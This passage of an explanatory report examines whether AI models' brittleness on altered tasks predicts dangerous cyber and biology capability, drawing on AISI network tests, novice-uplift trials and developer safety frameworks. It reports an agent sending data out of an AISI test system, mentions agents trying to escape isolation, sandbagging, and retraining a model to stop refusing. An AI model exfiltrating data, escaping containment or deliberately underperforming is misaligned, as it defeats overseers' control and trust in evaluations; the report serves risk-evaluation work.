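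An evaluator who took robustness as a sign of readiness for new situations would also have misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol. It was among the most robust of the ten models on Xu and colleagues' disturbed office tasks. In July 2026 it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It still failed every run on Zero Energy. The simplest explanation is that Zero Energy was too hard for it, which an evaluator could not have predicted from a small relative loss on easier work.

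The result has important limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a protective feature of the network that did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.

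Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Both views can be right, since the models may be capable of more than they showed on this network and still find other networks harder.

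### Agents on real systems

Success against real systems is good evidence that an agent can cope outside a benchmark, because those systems were not built to measure a skill, though it is poor evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

In July 2026, an evaluation at AISI led to a security incident. Monitoring flagged data leaving one of AISI's testing systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and traced the problem to one run. AISI had given the agent open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. The public does not get frontier models under this combination of conditions.

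Such an incident gives reason to doubt that agents falter as soon as they leave a familiar test environment. But one event doesn't give a success rate, and its difficulty depends on the barriers around the agent as well as on the agent's skill. It also doesn't show how the same agent would perform against an organisation whose defenders expected an attack.

Authorised work on a real system provides a second kind of evidence. For two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a staging version of AISI's research platform, a copy used to test changes. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted this fault or known about it, so a model could not have reproduced it from a published exercise. But experts worked with the models throughout, so it is impossible to tell what either would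 have found alone.

Criminals and states also use AI in attacks, but news reports of these attacks reveal even less about capability. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget writes that an AI-powered hack left some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services unavailable for days. Neither article says which models the attackers used or how much the models helped, and a skilled group might have succeeded without them.

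### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work suggests a different conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

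The participants had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core series: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
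| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the core sequence, but some evidence that it helped with the cell task.

The trial does not settle whether AI helps people complete the core sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Only nine people completed the sequence, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had expected when they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

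Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but they deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the statistical model after the trial.

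The participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only near the end. The researchers chose these models for their strong scores on biology tests and ran them without safety classifiers. All of them are old by late-2026 standards, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

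### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices with many of the same models, but only on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. Another 47 biology novices, who had scientific training and programming experience, did longer design and coding tasks under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

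With access to AI, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On a demanding test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

The participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. Even so, AI helped novices on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given them the scientific paper that described the method, so an AI model had less to add.

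When success rates are as low as they were for the core laboratory sequence, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so the main results of the two studies are roughly comparable. The intervals, 0.24 to 2.62 in the laboratory and 2.63 to 6.87 at the computer, do not quite overlap. The participants and tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but the benefit was probably much smaller in the laboratory.

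### Between a good answer and a working experiment

An evaluator who distrusted biology scores because AI models are brittle would have expected a disappointing laboratory result, and would have seemed right. But several other explanations would also account for that result.

Some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising by eye whether they look healthy, are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands. A model could answer every question about cell culture correctly, in any wording, and its user could still lack the manual skill to do the work.

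Users also have to judge whether the answers are correct. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but they still show a gap in the models' skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer of them.

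The computer study shows that novices using AI can score far below a model working alone, even without laboratory work. On a test of molecular biology, the best AI model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%, a relative loss of 49% that is larger than most of the losses from altered tasks. Part of this loss may have arisen because novices did not always use the best model. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring to a wrong DNA sequence in the laboratory would have led to worse results.

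Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, although a picture of unhealthy cells might have been more useful than a description. However, people who used the models more did not do better on the cell task, so encouraging heavier use might not have been enough.

One explanation does resemble brittleness. Experts write the questions in biology tests in precise technical language, whereas a novice may describe the same problem vaguely and leave out an important detail. If a model answers the expert's version correctly and the novice's version wrongly, its test score overstates the help a novice gets. Hong and colleagues recorded the participants' conversations, so researchers could test this directly:

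1. Choose questions that participants asked during the trial.
2. Have experts rewrite them in technical language without adding any information.
3. Give both versions to the same model several times, and have other experts judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Better answers to the rewritten questions would show that wording was part of the problem. If the answers improved only after experts added missing facts, the participants had not known what to report. The result of a trial with real novices already reflects either problem, so an evaluator who lowered that result further because the model was sensitive to wording would count the same weakness twice.

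Another reason for caution is that only 6.6% of the internet group, who worked without an AI model, completed the core sequence. The work was much harder for novices than the researchers had expected.

### Models with both kinds of result

The fairest test of whether brittleness predicts outcomes like these would measure both in the same models. Only five models in the experiments discussed so far have both a result on altered tasks and an individual result on one of AISI's simulated networks.

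| Model | Result on altered tasks | Result on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Solved 33% of disguised Blocksworld puzzles working alone | The Last Ones: averaged at most 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Lost 0.4 to 6.5 points, depending on the type of change to multiple-choice questions | The Last Ones: no complete attack by April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Lost 27% and 56% of its score on disturbed office tasks | The Last Ones: about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
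| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lost 4% and 25% of its score on the same office tasks | The Last Ones: less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lost 6% and 13% of its score on the same office tasks | The Last Ones: best result by July 2026; Zero Energy: no complete attack |

Only GPT-5.4 has a puzzle result, and its relative loss can't be calculated because the only figure available is the perturbed score. Only the last three models were given the same altered test. Claude Opus 4.5's losses come from a different kind of test.

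The most interesting comparison is between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because they had the same score on the general capability index that Xu and colleagues used. GLM-5.2 lost a much larger share of its score on both sets of disturbed tasks, but it got further in the attack. An evaluator who expected the more robust model to do better would have wrongly chosen DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives better evidence of this order. On its short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5. The short tasks therefore ranked the two open models correctly but overestimated both, since each did worse than its Claude counterpart in the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

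A stall like this might be the kind of failure that brittleness on altered tasks was supposed to reveal. But AISI says the record of completed steps cannot show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. To find out which, evaluators could start new runs just after the step where the model stalled. If it then progressed normally, that step was probably the obstacle, but if it soon stalled again, the problem was probably more general.

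Price also matters to a real attacker choosing between the two models. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly 39 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not get stuck at the same step every time.

Three models are far too few for a statistical conclusion. Even a perfect match between their order on altered tasks and their order in the attack could have been chance, since two unrelated rankings of three models agree one time in six. Comparing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro can refute the claim that the more robust of two similar models always does better in an attack, but it cannot show that robustness has no predictive value.

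The biology studies add no matched results for individual models. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, which Corrêa and colleagues tested on disguised planning tasks. But the participants could switch freely between models, so nobody can attribute a participant's success or failure to any one model.

### Failures that nobody reports

The models with the most striking successes are mostly missing from that table. The experiments on altered tasks described earlier provide no relative loss for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or either Astra model. Researchers who study alterations need many cheap runs, whereas AISI concentrates on the most capable models, so a model appears in both kinds of study mainly when both groups happen to be interested in it.

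Reported outcomes on real systems have a more serious bias, because successes are more likely to be noticed than failures. If an agent sends data out of a test system, monitoring may detect it and an organisation may publish a report, but an agent that tries to leave and fails may leave nothing unusual to notice. Similarly, a successful attack that shuts down a government service reaches the news, while one in which the AI model wrote useless code probably does not.

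Brittleness mostly causes failures, so a collection of successful attacks can make it look unimportant even when it prevents most attempts from working. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time and 20 attempts with another that succeeds 50% of the time. Each model produces about ten successful attacks. Someone who sees only the successes would conclude that the two models are equally capable, although the second is 50 times as reliable.

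The bias can also be in the opposite direction, so that known incidents are too few as well as unrepresentative. A careful attacker may never be detected, a company may keep a break-in secret, and researchers may withhold a biological result because publishing it would be dangerous.

Controlled tests avoid much of this problem if they report every attempt. AISI gave the number of runs on The Last Ones and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and published it even though AI made no detectable difference. An equivalent report of incidents on real systems would count all the runs under the same conditions, including those in which the agent tried to get out and failed.

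## How published risk assessments treat robustness

AI developers publish frameworks that set out how they will judge dangerous capabilities, and then reports that apply those rules to particular models. In their rules on testing, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for altered versions of tasks or provides for lowering a score because a model is brittle. Both companies pay more attention to tests that make a model look weaker than it is. In their frameworks, "robustness" usually means that people cannot easily get around a safeguard, such as a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

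### The rules on testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds but relies more on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months to explain how large it thinks the risks are and whether the benefits justify them.

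| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Section 3.1: approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract, with the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses | Section 3.2: put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk |
| Uncertainty | Section 3.1: treat one round of elicitation as a lower bound | Section 3.3: publish the evidence and the reasoning behind each risk judgement |
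| Safety margin | Section 4: start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | No fixed margin since October 2024 |
| Validity of tests | Section 3.3: consider the "methodological robustness" of the results | Section 3.4: ask internal reviewers to look for weak methods; section 3.6.1: choose outside reviewers who know how tests can mislead |
| Altered tasks | No requirement in section 3 | No requirement |

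In section 3.1 of its framework, OpenAI says it wants tests with high recall (they catch most of the models that have reached a threshold) and high precision (they are usually right when they indicate that a model has reached it). The precision goal could justify lowering some scores. Leaked answers reduce precision because a model can pass without the skill, so correcting a contaminated score fits the framework. But a drop on reworded tasks does not by itself show that the original result was a false alarm.

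Section 3.3 leaves the final judgement to people. Each automated test has a warning score, chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then reviews the results. If the model stays below the warning scores, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise, it can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts.

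Under this procedure, it matters when evaluators raise the issue of brittleness. In the earlier virology example, the warning score was 60%. A group that saw only the 54% score on the reworded questions might stop there. If it also saw the 72% score on the original questions, it could order a deeper study to find out why the scores differ.

Other developers are also concerned about underestimating capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared their safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the shared elements it lists is full elicitation, described there as testing in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do.

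The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more open-ended standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's public summary under the code and as its framework under a California law on frontier AI. Commitment 1 of the code, as quoted in METR (2025), requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice". Its wording does not name a test method, but if research showed that altered tasks improve risk judgements, a signatory could hardly justify leaving them out just because its competitors also leave them out. So far, there is little such research on hazardous tasks and none on puzzles.

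### Known and novel threats

The wording of a threshold affects how much altered tasks could reveal about whether a model meets it. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns novices and known threats, but a model can reach the Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic similarly distinguishes non-novel from novel weapons, and its threshold for novel weapons describes a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists.

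Memorised answers can be enough for a known threat, so a model's failure on a variant with changed rules is little evidence that it can't help with one. For a novel threat, the model has to solve problems with no published answers, so a biology task altered to make memory useless is closer to what evaluators want to measure.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly by breadth. A model can meet it by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and developing working attacks on them without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that could break into only one familiar kind of program would not qualify, however often it succeeded. Fresh or altered cybersecurity tasks can therefore help establish whether a model meets the definition, without evaluators having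 to multiply another test score by a robustness ratio.

OpenAI also accepts inability as grounds for arguing that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, will not cause severe harm. Its framework lists several possible arguments, including that the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks on its own. Unreliability over long plans is relevant here because no human accomplice would be there to repair mistakes. But a model that notices its own mistakes could still recover from them, so evaluators would also have to test for this ability.

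### Safety margins and upward corrections

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for a buffer that would let a model's scale grow sixfold before it might reach a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results and a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries. Version 2.2, from May 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

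A fixed discount for brittleness would face the same objection as the fixed buffer. To set the discount, evaluators would need to know how much a drop in performance on altered tasks reduces the danger, and they know even less about that than about how capability grows with scale.

A discount can also cancel a safety margin. Suppose a developer thinks that danger begins at a score of 60% and decides to act at 50%. If it then cuts every score by a quarter for brittleness, a model has to score about 67% before the developer acts (0.75 × 67 ≈ 50), which is seven points above the score where the developer thinks danger begins.

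OpenAI's framework describes one upward correction for a score that differs from real performance. It applies to sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would under real conditions, for example by deliberately doing badly. If evaluators cannot overcome this, OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound based on results without sandbagging. Sandbagging could also cause a large gap between scores on two versions of a task, if the model recognised only one version as a test. The higher score would then be the better guide, whichever version it came from.

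Ordinary mistakes in testing can also make scores too low. Anthropic's (2026) log of updates to the policy includes an October 2024 review that found some evaluations had lacked basic techniques. Evaluators had not always let a model try several times and keep the best answer, or prompted it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps.

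The log also records Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research. But Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So that it would not rely on those assessments alone, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

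### Meta's tests of a coding model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses Code World Model, a fairly small model that writes and analyses code, before the release of its weights. Meta compared it with three open models already available: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss. Meta tried several system prompts for each area of capability and reported the best result. For biology questions without tools, Code World Model did best with no system prompt.

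In the cybersecurity tests, each model attempted each task ten times and passed a task if it succeeded at least once. Meta chose this rule because real attackers also have several chances. It limited each attempt to 15 minutes after observing that successful runs usually finished well before then, so the limit is less likely to have made the models look much less capable than they are.

| Test | Code World Model | The three other models |
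|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 exercises) | 10 solved | 7 to 11 solved |
| Hack The Box (10 practice machines) | None taken over | None taken over |
| Hack The Box, average share of intermediate steps | 41% | 42% to 54% |
| Private software exploits (12 tasks) | 1 solved | 1 to 2 solved |

On the Hack The Box machines, Meta told the agent what kinds of weakness were present and which steps to take. If the agent failed a step, Meta supplied the output of a successful attempt and let it continue, so an early mistake could not hide skill at later steps. The models failed to take over any machine even with this much help, which is good evidence of a real limit in their capability.

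The private software exploits come closest to a test on altered tasks. Each of the 12 templates can produce many versions in which a program arranges its memory differently, so an attack that depends on one fixed arrangement will fail on others. Meta reports one overall result per model, not separate scores for each arrangement, so readers cannot calculate the relative loss in score when the arrangement changes. It does list the main kinds of failure, including too much guessing and an inability to go beyond widely documented techniques. This list is more useful than a percentage discount because it identifies the missing skill.

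Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions, so Meta also used another language model to extract the intended choice. Removing this obstacle to performance brings the scores closer to the models' competence.

Meta concluded that Code World Model's cybersecurity capabilities were comparable to or below those of the other open models, and rated the risk "moderate". A uniform discount for brittleness, such as 25% off all four scores, would not have changed their order. Brittleness would affect the comparison only if Code World Model were much more or less brittle than the others, and scores of one or two out of 12 could not reveal such a difference.

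The ten-attempt scores leave out the single-attempt success rate, which a risk assessment would need for an attack in which every step must work the first time.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain Code World Model to make it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues made the opposite assumption about gpt-oss, another model with published weights. Their aim was to estimate how capable a skilled attacker could make the model, and they proceeded in three steps:

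1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. With some adjustment, this left its general abilities intact.
2. They trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks and on the use of tools, such as a web browser.
3. They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level, and with open models that anyone could already use.

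The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on three other biology tests. It performed about as well as o3 on four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. It averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had.

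Wallace and colleagues also included the biology questions from WMDP, a public test, in the training material, though most evaluators would try to keep them out of a model's training data. Including them makes sense when the goal is maximum capability, because an attacker has no reason to avoid them, but they are then useless for measuring the retrained copy. In cybersecurity, the team kept the hardest exercises for the final test and removed exercises from Cybench that overlapped with their other material.

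An average over many wordings estimates what ordinary users get from a model as it stands. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how far someone could improve the model, so a weakness mattered only if it remained after an attempt to remove it. Evaluators could use the same method for brittleness by training a copy of the model on altered tasks, then testing it on new tasks with different alterations. If the performance loss disappeared, an attacker who could retrain the model could remove it too. If most of the loss remained, evaluators would have a much better reason to lower the risk estimate.

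Meta's assumption about attackers is hard to defend when a model's weights are published. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already released versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so a user with no expertise can download one. Meta acknowledges that retraining would have made its assessment more complete and plans to include it in future. Meta's conclusion may still be right, because Code World Model scored no higher overall than models that attackers could already obtain and retrain. But retraining might help one model more than another, and Meta's results cannot show whether it would.

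The main accounts of Meta's cybersecurity tests and OpenAI's biology tests describe these practices:

| Practice | Meta, cybersecurity | Wallace and colleagues, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | 12 private templates | Unpublished material in at least two of the four main tests |
| Several phrasings | Several standing instructions, best result reported; no rewording of tasks described | None described |
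| Repeated attempts | Ten per task, one success enough | Most common of several answers, on two tests |
| Contamination checks | Private tasks, but no separate check described | Unpublished material, but no separate check described |
| Perturbed scores | Varied memory layouts, but no separate scores | None described |
| Role in the verdict | Best-of-ten results supported a "moderate" rating | Results after retraining contributed to the decision to release |

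In both assessments, the prompts, attempts and training are chosen to find a model's best performance. Fresh tasks are the main safeguard against memorised answers.

### When tests cannot rule a capability out

Developers often have to decide before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, given strong results in preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its upcoming model Astra. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. It reported that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the finding describes what the model can do under good conditions, not its average performance. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is consistent with this.

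If OpenAI treats a model as Critical, version 2 of the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm could therefore delay a useful product for months. This is a good reason to check for contamination, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recently discovered flaws.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar standard of doubt. It assessed 18 models from several companies and placed them in green, yellow or red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said firmer claims would need more detailed threat models and deeper tests. The results cover models available by July 2025 and are weak evidence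 about those of late 2026.

Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmarks are an unreliable guide to real-world behaviour, and the warning applies to low scores as well as high ones. A developer therefore has reason to doubt a strong result on a familiar test. If the score drops when the test is altered, though, the warning does not justify assuming that the real danger is smaller by the same amount.

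In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating its models from the internet. It tests that isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

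A drop in score on altered tasks would change little in such an argument for a model that OpenAI already treats as dangerous, because the protection comes from isolation and monitoring. The drop matters more when a developer argues that a model is too weak to need those protections.
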